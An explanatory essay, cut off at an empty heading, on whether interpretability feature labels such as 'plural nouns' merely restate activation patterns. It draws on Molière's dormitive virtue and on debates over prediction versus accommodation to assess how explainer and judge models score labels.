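# When a feature label only restates the activation pattern, and how to test for it

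## What a feature label claims, and when a sentence explains nothing

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns", of what makes one small part of a neural network respond. Researchers use labels in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The networks discussed here are language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. A single model can have millions of parts to label, so researchers often have another language model write the labels.

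A label can fit every example its writer saw and still carry no information beyond those examples. Philosophers know this defect from a joke of Molière's, in which a student says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. They still disagree about what is wrong with his answer, and their disagreement helps us decide what a label has to do.

### Features, activations and labels

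A language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, at every token. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in that internal state, and its activation is the number that measures its strength at a given token. The feature "fires" when its activation is above zero or above a threshold the researcher sets. Researchers use the term more loosely than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called "features", from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit, and finds that most researchers now mean the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

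Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly both to lipstick and to wild boars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, the internal state x becomes

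x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction representing one feature of the dictionary, and the f in front of it is that feature's activation on the given text. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of the internal state that the SAE does not reproduce. Marks and colleagues gave the dictionary 64 times as many directions as the internal state has dimensions. A penalty during training pushed most activations to zero, so only a few features are active at any one token.

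This procedure gives each feature an index number but no label, such as number 31,164,353 in an SAE that the AI company Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A person or a language model then has to look at the texts on which the feature fires and write a label, in this case "Golden Gate Bridge".

Suppose a feature labeled "plural nouns" fires on "dogs", "keys" and "teachers" and stays at zero on "dog", "key" and "teacher". Solinsky and Pakhomov found similar features in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and in the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. These features affect which verb form the model writes next, since an English verb agrees with its subject ("the men in the park" takes "are", not "is"). When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed such features from the internal state at a plural subject, the models continued with singular verbs.

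### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), the hypochondriac of the title plays a medical student in a mock examination. The examiners ask why opium makes people sleep. He answers in comic Latin that opium has a *vertus dormitiva*, a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus applauds and welcomes him into the profession.

Most philosophers since have agreed that the answer fails, but they disagree about why. Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, separates four complaints. The most familiar is that nothing explains itself, so an explanation has to differ from its explanandum, the fact it is supposed to explain. If having a dormitive virtue is just reliably putting people to sleep, the student has only repeated the fact. Joseph Glanvill made this complaint in 1665 about the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat,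 calling it "an empty dry return to the Question". Locke observed that attributing digestion to a faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting.

A defender may reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the sleep it causes. This reply avoids the circularity but makes the virtue mysterious, because nobody can observe it and the only evidence for it is the sleep it was supposed to explain. Taylor pairs the objections of distance and mystery because answering either one exposes the defender to the other.

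Other critics object that the student's answer lacks causal detail. Jennifer McKitrick contrasts it with a better answer, that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to the same receptors in the brain. On this view, the dormitive virtue is at best a placeholder for that explanation. The last complaint is that the virtue is too specific. Some historians credit Newton with the view that a few fundamental powers may explain things, but that a power to induce sleep is far too narrow to be one of them. Taylor regards this as the most peripheral of the four complaints.

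These complaints change in relative importance when we apply them to features. Mystery matters much less, because activations can be measured exactly and scholastic virtues could not. Distance and causal detail matter just as much, because "it fires on plural nouns" doesn't explain how the network gets from the token "dogs" to a high activation. Specificity looks more serious here than in Taylor's ranking. Malebranche mocked philosophers who gave fire as many faculties as it has effects. One of the SAEs that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on Pythia-70m has 32,768 features, and a researcher who names them all after their firing patterns risks positing a separate dormitive virtue for each.

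### Testable content

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed a standard for separating real explanations from empty ones. They treat an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the phenomenon being explained. The conclusion must follow from the premises, and the derivation must need the laws. The premises must be true, and they must be testable in principle by observation or experiment.

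Hempel and Oppenheim's example of a failed explanation is the entelechy, a vital force that some biologists invoked to account for living things. It fails because its believers had no laws about it and no indirect way of checking them, not because it is invisible. Gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have laws about their strength and indirect ways of checking them. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that "explanatory power never resides in a concept" but in the laws in which the concept has a place. They also held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless somebody who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event.

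Requiring testable content is not enough to rule out the explanation given by Molière's student. "Opium has a dormitive virtue" implies that opium puts people to sleep, which anyone can test. Hempel and Oppenheim note that premises which entail an observable fact thereby have some empirical content. By the same reasoning, so does a sentence that merely repeats the explanandum. They exclude complete self-explanation by separately requiring that the explanandum not follow from the particular conditions alone. This rules out explaining that Mary is blonde by citing the law of gravitation and "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed", since the derivation doesn't use the law.

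That clause covers only single events. The examiners in the play ask about a regularity, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they had no criterion for explaining regularities. In their example, Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow validly from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases, but the derivation explains nothing. A useful requirement for labels is therefore stricter than the one they wrote down, because it demands that an explanation have testable content beyond what it is meant to explain. A proposed explanation without such content is a restatement.

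### What the student got right

The answer is more informative than its reputation suggests. As Taylor remarks, it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. An examiner who had wondered whether the patients were merely tired, or whether the room was dark, would learn from it to look at the opium.

The dormitive virtue explanation also does better when the question is about a difference between two cases. Taylor compares "Opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue" with the explanation that Laura fell asleep more quickly than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not. Few people find the second explanation laughable. It explains the difference between the two women by naming something that one had and the other lacked.

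Elliott Sober disputes the assumption behind the charge of circularity, which is that attributing a disposition to a thing is equivalent to stating the matching conditional. On that assumption, "opium has a dormitive virtue" means only that people would fall asleep if they took opium. Sober describes three theoretical positions in psychology whose defenders deny that a certain disposition exists but do not question the matching conditional. If those positions are even coherent, the two statements are not equivalent. Sober also rejects the demand that one must find the physical basis of a disposition before speaking of it. However, he has argued elsewhere that explaining certain evolutionary outcomes by "fitness" would amount to a dormitive virtue explanation.

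The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes stock examples in which either the disposition or the conditional holds without the other. In one, a dead electrical wire is connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it has no disposition to do so because it is dead. In another, a glass inside good packing is fragile although it would not break if struck. Some philosophers defend the simple equivalence by including the device or the packing in the description of the disposition, so the question is still open. But if Sober is right, the student has said something about opium that could be false even while people who take it go on falling asleep, so the claim is more than a restatement.

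Taylor gives no final verdict on the student. On Taylor's account, an explanation must report that one thing depends on another, and the kind of dependence must suit the occasion. Whether sleep depends on a virtue in the opium is a question for metaphysics. Even if it does, a medical examination normally calls for a mechanism, so the student may deserve the laughter for giving the wrong kind of explanation rather than for giving no explanation.

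### One label, two questions

The plural-noun feature fires on the opening words "The teachers". Saying that it fired there because it is a plural-noun feature gives the same kind of answer as the student's, if "plural-noun feature" means only a feature that was active on these words and others like them.

A more generous reading is possible if the feature also fires on plural nouns that nobody had looked at when the label was written. The label then describes a regularity, "teachers" is an instance of it, and Hempel and Oppenheim would grant that someone could have predicted the firing. But the label doesn't explain why the feature fires on plural nouns at all, because it only restates that regularity.

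Ask instead why the model continued with "are" and not "is". Marks and colleagues measure this preference as

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the word after the given text. The value of m for "The teachers" is a fact about the model's output. The activation is a fact about its internal state, at an earlier step of the computation. Between the two there is the distance that Taylor's critics found missing, and a claim that the model produced "are" because a plural-noun feature was active could turn out false. It does turn out false for some features. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that Pythia-70m marks more features on plural nouns than have any effect on the verb when altered. For a feature without such an effect, "plural nouns" may be a perfectly accurate label and still be useless as an answer to the question about "are".

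The experiments also have the same form as the case of Laura and Sarah. Both teams use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and ask what explains the difference in the verb.

Whether a label is a restatement therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. To judge the label "plural nouns", we first have to decide which fact it is supposed to explain, and on which texts.

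Even a good answer to the question about "are" may lack causal detail. Interpretability can supply it, as morphine and its receptors do in explaining why opium causes sleep. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject–verb agreement in the model Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another. Some of the neurons amplify the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The head moves this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. Other neurons there raise the probability of the correct verb form, though a few appear to lower it.

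### Summary, input claim and role claim

A label such as "plural nouns" could be meant as any of three claims. The weakest is a summary of the examples the label's author saw. An input claim goes further and states which texts make the feature fire, including texts nobody has examined. A role claim states what the feature does in the model's computation. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and says that input-oriented and output-oriented descriptions predict different things.

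A summary makes no predictions, so it is wrong only if it misdescribes the examples, and rereading them is enough to check it. A summary can be all that a label's author wants. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) derives labels from the texts on which each feature fires most strongly and presents them as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names. A summary does compress its material, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, closely connect understanding with compression. They add that a zip file generally does not give more understanding than the original. The compression they mean lets someone reproduce the observations or predict future ones, and they also want interpretability's explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

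A summary label can mislead readers who take it as a claim about which inputs activate the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this concern about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The name fits the strongest activations, but most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

An input claim has to predict both where the feature will fire on new text and where it won't. If "plural nouns" is an input claim, the feature should fire on "lamps" and "monks" even though neither word was among the examples, and it should stay at zero on "lamp" and "monk". A reasonable label can easily fail this test. Among the features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found at the first stage of Pythia-70m, where the model looks up a stored vector for each token, one responds most strongly to plural nouns for people, such as "men", "women" and "children".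 Another responds mostly to concrete objects, such as balloons, lamps and trucks, and a third tends to respond to words related to art, learning and religion, such as "poems", "monks" and "songs". A labeller who saw only the top few words for any of these features might well write "plural nouns", which would be true of every word they saw but too broad for the feature.

The wording of an input claim also determines which changes to the text should leave the feature's firing unchanged. The survey observes that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track that contrast when the word changes, whereas a feature for a particular word need not keep firing when that word is replaced. Read strictly, the grammatical description "plural nouns" implies that the feature fires on "deer" in "two deer" but not in "one deer". No feature at the first stage of Pythia-70m can do this, because activation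 there depends only on the token, and "deer" is the same token in both phrases.

Some input claims look like role claims. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in a late layer that fires before forms of the word "be" in any language. This description covers only where the neuron fires. It doesn't establish that the neuron helps produce those forms, because a neuron could fire reliably at that point without contributing to the word that follows.

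A role claim has to predict what happens when someone changes the activation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if a feature corresponds to a concept, raising or suppressing its activation should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. For a plural-noun feature, that behaviour is the choice of verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov took sentences like "The men that the dog sees" and replaced the activation of the feature for people at the subject with its activation in the singular version of the same sentence. On average, this moved the model's preference between singular and plural verbs 53 percent of the way to its singular value. Putting the plural activation into the singular sentence moved the preference only 11 percent of the way to its plural value. So "this feature makes the verb plural" is too simple even for a feature with a real effect, because removing the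 feature changes the preference much more than adding it does.

An effect under manipulation is also not enough to show that the model uses a feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a later-layer feature that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value just before the verb, in sentences where "dog" comes between "men" and its verb. In unaltered text, however, the feature's activation followed the number of "dog", the nearer noun, rather than "men", the noun the verb must agree with. They concluded that Pythia-70m does not use this feature at all for agreement over that distance. They now also require a candidate feature's activations in ordinary operation to fall into two separate ranges, one where the supposed role applies and one where it does not.

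Their own descriptions of features now state both when a feature is active and what it affects. They describe one early feature as distinctively present on plural nouns for living things and partly responsible for plural agreement in later verbs. A test on new nouns could refute the first claim without refuting the second, and an experiment on the verb could do the opposite.

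## How labels are written and scored

Researchers now usually use language models to both write and test feature labels. One model, the explainer, reads excerpts in which a feature fired and writes a label. Another, the judge, reads the label and predicts where the feature fires in a set of test excerpts. The same model can do both jobs. The label's score measures how closely the predictions match the true activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the procedure underlies most current evaluations of how interpretable SAE features are.

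### Writing the label

A researcher first runs a large body of ordinary text through the model and records each feature's activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used ten million tokens from a public text collection. On that text, in SAEs with about 131,000 features each, an average of 15 percent of the features never fired, and 30 percent fired no more than 200 times. With a collection closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1 percent never fired. A feature that never fires can't be labeled this way, so the choice of text partly determines which features get labels.

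A program then selects excerpts in which the feature fires, marks the tokens where it fires, and puts the excerpts into a prompt. EleutherAI, the research group behind this version of the pipeline, illustrated the format in a July 2024 blog post. The marked words in its three sample excerpts are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so an explainer model would probably write something like "idioms". Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activations listed after each excerpt. They asked it for a concise description of what the excerpts have in common.

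A summary would satisfy that instruction. The explainer's only evidence about where the feature doesn't activate is the unmarked words in the same excerpts. The label serves as a claim about which inputs activate the feature only when a judge applies it to other text.

The choice of excerpts affects what the explainer writes. Bills and colleagues used the excerpts with the highest activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, these worked better than random ones. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest excerpts were concise and specific but often missed the feature's weaker firings. They found that labels written from excerpts across the whole range of strengths covered more of the firings, but some were too broad to be informative. A test that uses only the strongest excerpts would not show that the narrow labels miss weaker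 firings.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The judge receives the label and a test excerpt and predicts the activation at every token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's code, which in simpler notation is

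r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the true activation at a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens in all test excerpts together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Take a plural-noun feature and the sentence "The two dogs chased teachers away". Suppose the true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 10, 0, so that the feature fires on "dogs" and a little more strongly on "teachers". A judge that reads the label "plural nouns" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. The true activations average 3 and the predictions 3⅓, which gives these deviations:

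| Token | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −3 | −3⅓ | 10 |
| two | −3 | −3⅓ | 10 |
| dogs | 5 | 6⅔ | 33⅓ |
| chased | −3 | −3⅓ | 10 |
| teachers | 7 | 6⅔ | 46⅔ |
| away | −3 | −3⅓ | 10 |

The products add up to 120. The squared deviations add up to 110 for the activations and 133⅓ for the predictions, so the score is 120 / √(110 × 133⅓), or 0.99. The wrong prediction for "dogs" lowers the score by only 0.01. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so it would have been the same if the judge had predicted 5 for both nouns instead of 10.

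If the label is instead "the words 'dogs' and 'teachers'", the judge predicts the same six numbers, and the score is again 0.99. This label only lists the words on which the feature was seen to fire, but simulation compares only predictions with activations, and both labels lead to the same predictions on this sentence. The predictions differ on "The lamps hummed", where the judge would predict a firing from "plural nouns" but none from the list. If the feature fires on "lamps", the list's score falls. If it stays at zero, the list may be the better input claim, since some features do respond to only a few words. The score can distinguish the two labels only if the test includes such sentences.

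### What Bills and colleagues found

OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". In a sample of 400 of these neurons, Chen found an average score of 0.16.

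These scores come from testing labels on a mixture of random excerpts and the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht explain that most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any firings to predict. But the mixture gives the strongest excerpts far more weight than they have in ordinary text. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is much narrower than everything the neuron responds to.

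OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". The procedure covers neither the mechanism that produces the activations nor their effects on later computation. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. "Periods" would be the right label in both cases and would get the same score, even though the neuron has a different role in each.

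Bills and colleagues considered a more direct test, which replaces a neuron's activations with the judge's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. It took too much compute for routine use, so they relied mostly on correlation as a proxy. Huang, Geiger and colleagues later audited their labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence.

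### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI mainly objected to simulation because it favours broad labels. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall, meaning it covers every firing, but low precision, because the feature stays at zero on most matching text. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but misses the firings after "won't". According to EleutherAI, a judge could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

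How well an overly broad label scores depends on the test excerpts. Suppose they contain 10,000 tokens, and the feature fires equally strongly on 20 uses of "stop" and nowhere else. A judge given a label that covers every "stop" predicts that the feature will fire on all of them. If the excerpts contain only five other uses of "stop", the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.89. If they contain 180 others, it falls to 0.31. A test built largely from excerpts in which the feature fires strongly will tend to give the broad label a high score, because it includes few uses of "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire.

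Bills and colleagues had run into the same problem. Their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

EleutherAI addressed this by treating a label as a classifier that should separate text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't. Paulo and colleagues argue that because SAE features rarely fire, predicting when a feature fires matters much more than predicting how strongly, and a test should include plenty of text on which it doesn't fire. They replaced simulation's numerical predictions with simpler questions.

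In detection, the judge reads the label and several whole, unmarked excerpts, and decides which ones make the feature fire. EleutherAI's first version used 50 firing excerpts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random excerpts where the feature did not fire. The judge saw them five at a time in mixed order. Because the judge does not have to identify the token responsible, a label that describes the right kind of passage can score well even if it is wrong about the token.

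In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks match the label. EleutherAI took 70 excerpts in which the feature fires, marked the firing tokens in 50 of them, and marked randomly chosen other tokens in the remaining 20. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context they need can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

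Researchers often report the results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing examples accepted + share of other examples rejected)

A judge that accepts everything gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses. Other papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen firing example higher than a randomly chosen silent one, so guessing also gives 0.5.

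Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 test excerpts each, using Llama 70B as the judge. Detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 if the judge had to write out a number for every token.

People also rated how well 81 labels described excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This agreement is useful evidence that the judges read labels roughly as people do, but it is weak evidence against restatement, because a person comparing a label with an excerpt would also give full marks to a list of the firing words.

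The remedy only partly works. EleutherAI admitted in the same post that detection and fuzzing remain biased toward recall, because counterexamples drawn at random are "a weak signal for precision". If none of the 20 random excerpts contains the word "stop", a judge with the broad label would accept all 50 firing excerpts and reject all 20 silent ones, giving the label a perfect detection score. EleutherAI's researchers also inspected the fuzzing results by hand and found that the judge failed to recognise the wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were on random tokens.

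Detection is a better test than a single sentence about dogs and teachers. If the feature fires on plural nouns in general, the 50 firing excerpts will contain many nouns other than those two, so a label that lists only "dogs" and "teachers" will fail. Labels that are too broad are much more likely to pass.

### Current practice

Papers from 2026 mostly keep the explainer and the judge but use detection or fuzzing more often than token-by-token simulation. Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' software library, makes their version easy to copy. The default run in its documentation (EleutherAI, *Automated Interpretability*) records activations on ten million tokens, uses Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels, and scores them by detection. Many researchers also take ready-made labels from Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for individual features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) treats Neuronpedia's labels,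 which come from the method of Bills and colleagues, as the state of the art to improve on.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, wrote labels for 16,384 features with Llama 3.1 70B and compared them with labels that two other models had written for Neuronpedia. They scored all three sets of labels by fuzzing, detection and an embedding score, which measures the similarity between numerical representations of the label and of each excerpt without using a judge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which two models each write labels and test the other's, using excerpts from different articles than those the explainer saw. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, limit their labels to 20 words and discard features whose labels score too low.

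| Work | Excerpts for writing a label | Excerpts for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 firing | 100 firing, 100 silent |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 firing, five from each quarter of the strength range | Firing and random silent ones |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 10 of the strongest, plus five from each quarter | Up to 50 firing, 50 random silent |
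| Van der Ben and colleagues | The 10 strongest | 10 firing, 10 silent (for detection) |
| Dugan and colleagues | 10 documents | 50 documents |

An explainer typically sees 10 to 40 excerpts and a judge 20 to 200. The GPT-2 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia that Chen examined are at the low end of the judge's range, with 20 excerpts where the feature fires and five where it doesn't.

Samples this small can make a single feature's score unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each feature, each time drawing ten excerpts at random from the feature's 100 strongest and having the explainer write a new label. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature got the same score every time. For simulation, the share was about zero in both models they tested.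 For detection, it was 0.18 in one and 0.07 in the other. Except under fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another little or no more than they would by chance. Average scores over many features were much steadier. A score of 0.9 for one label is therefore poor evidence unless somebody has repeated the test with other excerpts.

Detection scores also depend on how strongly the feature fires in the test excerpts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.82 to 0.84 for a set of learned features when tested on the excerpts where they fired most strongly, and 0.69 to 0.73 when tested on a uniform sample of all the excerpts where they fired.

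The name of a score does not reliably show what the judge did. Dugan and colleagues report a "simulation score", but their judge sorts whole documents into bands by how strongly the feature fires, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. To know what a published score supports, readers have to check the prompt and the choice of excerpts.

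Sometimes the same model writes the label and scores it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gave GPT-4o the strongest excerpts for each of 100 features and had it return a description and an interpretability score in a single answer. Human annotators checked its work, which helps show that GPT-4o applies the scoring rubric as people would. But the method doesn't test whether the description predicts anything about excerpts GPT-4o hasn't seen, so a description that only restates the excerpts it was given could receive full marks.

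## Keep the examples that produced the label out of its test

An explainer must be given some of the excerpts on which a feature fires, and it writes the label to fit them. If the test reuses those excerpts, the label will do well on them whether or not it describes the feature. Philosophers of science have long debated how much evidence such a fit provides. Their debate helps us decide which excerpts belong in a test, and it also shows that the fit sometimes does count as evidence.

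### Prediction and accommodation

A hypothesis accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if the author did not. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) illustrates the difference with three scientists. The first makes a new prediction from her theory, tests it and is right. The second collects evidence and then changes her theory to match. The third gathers evidence in secret, fits her theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" the result she already has. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. If so, she must be pretending to have better support than she has, which implies that predictions support a theory more than accommodations do.

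A prediction in this sense can be about something already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the example of Mercury's orbit, whose odd behaviour astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it. According to Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use that behaviour to construct relativity, so it could still count as a success for the theory. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel, meaning that the author did not build the theory to fit it.

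Use-novelty is the right standard for labels because researchers usually record a feature's activations before anyone writes a label. An old recording can test a new label if nobody used the recording to write, revise or choose that label.

### Giere, Howson and Maher

In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, the philosopher Giere discusses a wave model of diffraction that Augustin Fresnel entered for a French Academy of Sciences prize in 1818. The model gave the right pattern of light and dark for the shadow of a straight edge, but the judges were not convinced. Giere thinks they had good reason, because Fresnel had refused to consider any model that got the straight edge wrong. Whatever model he submitted was therefore almost certain to get it right, even if it was wrong about diffraction in general.

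One of the judges, Poisson, then calculated that Fresnel's model implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disk's shadow. Poisson and his colleagues apparently did not expect one. François Arago did the experiment, the spot appeared, and Fresnel won the prize. The spot had played no part in Fresnel's choice of model, so a wrong model would probably have failed this test.

Giere concludes that a good test must be likely to accept a true hypothesis and likely to reject a false one. The straight-edge pattern could meet only the first requirement. In a later work quoted by the encyclopedia, Giere makes the stronger claim that facts built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

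Colin Howson replied that this can't be right in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his counterexample, an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose we draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and get black 620 times. We conclude that about 62 percent of the tickets are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well, because the true share is almost certainly within five percentage points of 62.

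Deborah Mayo explains the flaw in the stronger argument. A guaranteed fit is a problem only when a false hypothesis would also be guaranteed to fit. If we calculate a class's average test score from the students' scores, the average will fit the scores whatever they are, but a wrong average would not fit them.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gives an example in which prediction and accommodation seem to differ greatly. Someone watches 99 coin tosses, which look random, reports them correctly, and adds that the 100th will be heads. Most people Maher asked put the probability of heads at about ½. If someone instead writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match, people think heads is almost certain on the last toss.

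Maher explains this by treating the successful predictions as evidence of a reliable method. Suppose we initially think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the person has a method for foreseeing coin tosses. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by chance is (½)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so after 99 successes the odds in favour of a reliable method are more than 10²⁰ to one. Reading back 99 observed tosses is equally easy with or without such a method, so the chance that the person has one stays at one in a billion.

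Marc Lange changed one detail of the story by making the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the forecast for the 100th about equally in both cases. Lange attributes this to the pattern we can now see connecting the tosses. An apparently random sequence looks like an arbitrary list, so confirming 99 of its items gives us almost no evidence about the next.

### What this means for labels

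Howson's urn hypothesis works because we already know that every draw has the same chance of being black, so we only need the data to estimate that chance. An explainer has no such background theory. Nobody knows in advance whether a given feature responds to anything a short phrase can describe, and the explainer can write any phrase. Van der Ben and colleagues instructed it in their prompt to "focus on the common pattern across all examples". This instruction plays the same role for the label as Fresnel's rule about straight edges did for his model.

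Suppose the source excerpts for a feature have it firing on "men", "women" and "children". The label "plural nouns" fits all of them, but so do "plural nouns for people" and "irregular plurals". These labels make different predictions about other words:

| Label | "teachers" | "lamps" | "mice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | fires | fires | fires |
| Plural nouns for people | fires | silent | silent |
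| Irregular plurals | silent | silent | fires |

At most one of the three can be right about all of the new words, and the source excerpts don't tell us which.

A label's fit to its source excerpts is still some evidence for it if the label is short and the excerpts are varied. If a feature fires on 40 excerpts that each contain a different plural noun, it would be a strange coincidence if the nouns were irrelevant. As in Lange's alternating tosses, the pattern is visible in the data. But the fit doesn't establish the label's exact boundaries, and it isn't evidence for a longer label with several clauses or a list of words. A label that merely summarizes its excerpts, like Mayo's class average, can be true of all of them without being informative about any others.

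Excerpts are easy to get, so there is rarely a reason to rely on this weaker support. The main practical difficulty is that source material can get into the test in several ways, some easy to miss.

### Scoring on the source excerpts

The most obvious leak is scoring the label on the excerpts the explainer saw. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns and fires on a different one in each of 20 source excerpts. A label that lists those 20 words and the label "plural nouns" both cover all 20 firings. Now take 100 new firings, of which 12 involve words on the list. The list has a recall of 12 percent, while "plural nouns" covers all 100.

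In *ScopeSAE*, GPT-4o describes the excerpts that most strongly activate a feature and scores the feature in the same answer. The full prompt, printed in an appendix, uses a scale from 1 to 5, where a 5 means a "clear pattern with no deviating examples" and a 4 allows one or two exceptions. GPT-4o looks for these exceptions in the same excerpts it has just described, and the protocol includes no second set.

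The new SAE averaged 4.44 on this scale, against 4.15 to 4.25 for three other designs. This is reasonable evidence that its features' strongest excerpts look more uniform, but not that the descriptions would predict when the features fire on other excerpts. The human check doesn't test that either, because people used the same prompts and rubric as GPT-4o. They gave the same score as GPT-4o for 91 of 100 features.

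The paper describes feature F1655 as "enforcing or imposing rules" and reports that it fires on "impose", "imposed", "imposes", "imposition" and "enforce". All three printed excerpts contain "impose", and one is about brands that impose their jargon on us, which fits "rules" only loosely. The feature may respond to the concept or only to a few words. Both explanations fit the listed words, so a score based on those words can't distinguish them.

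A reader can usually find this leak by comparing the prompt that asks for the label with the prompt that asks for the score. If there is only one prompt, or if both receive the same excerpts, the score measures how well the label fits the excerpts it was written from. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about the firing examples that Neuronpedia displays. These give users an idea of what the feature responds to, but they can't show whether a label would also fit text where the feature doesn't fire.

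### Near-duplicate texts

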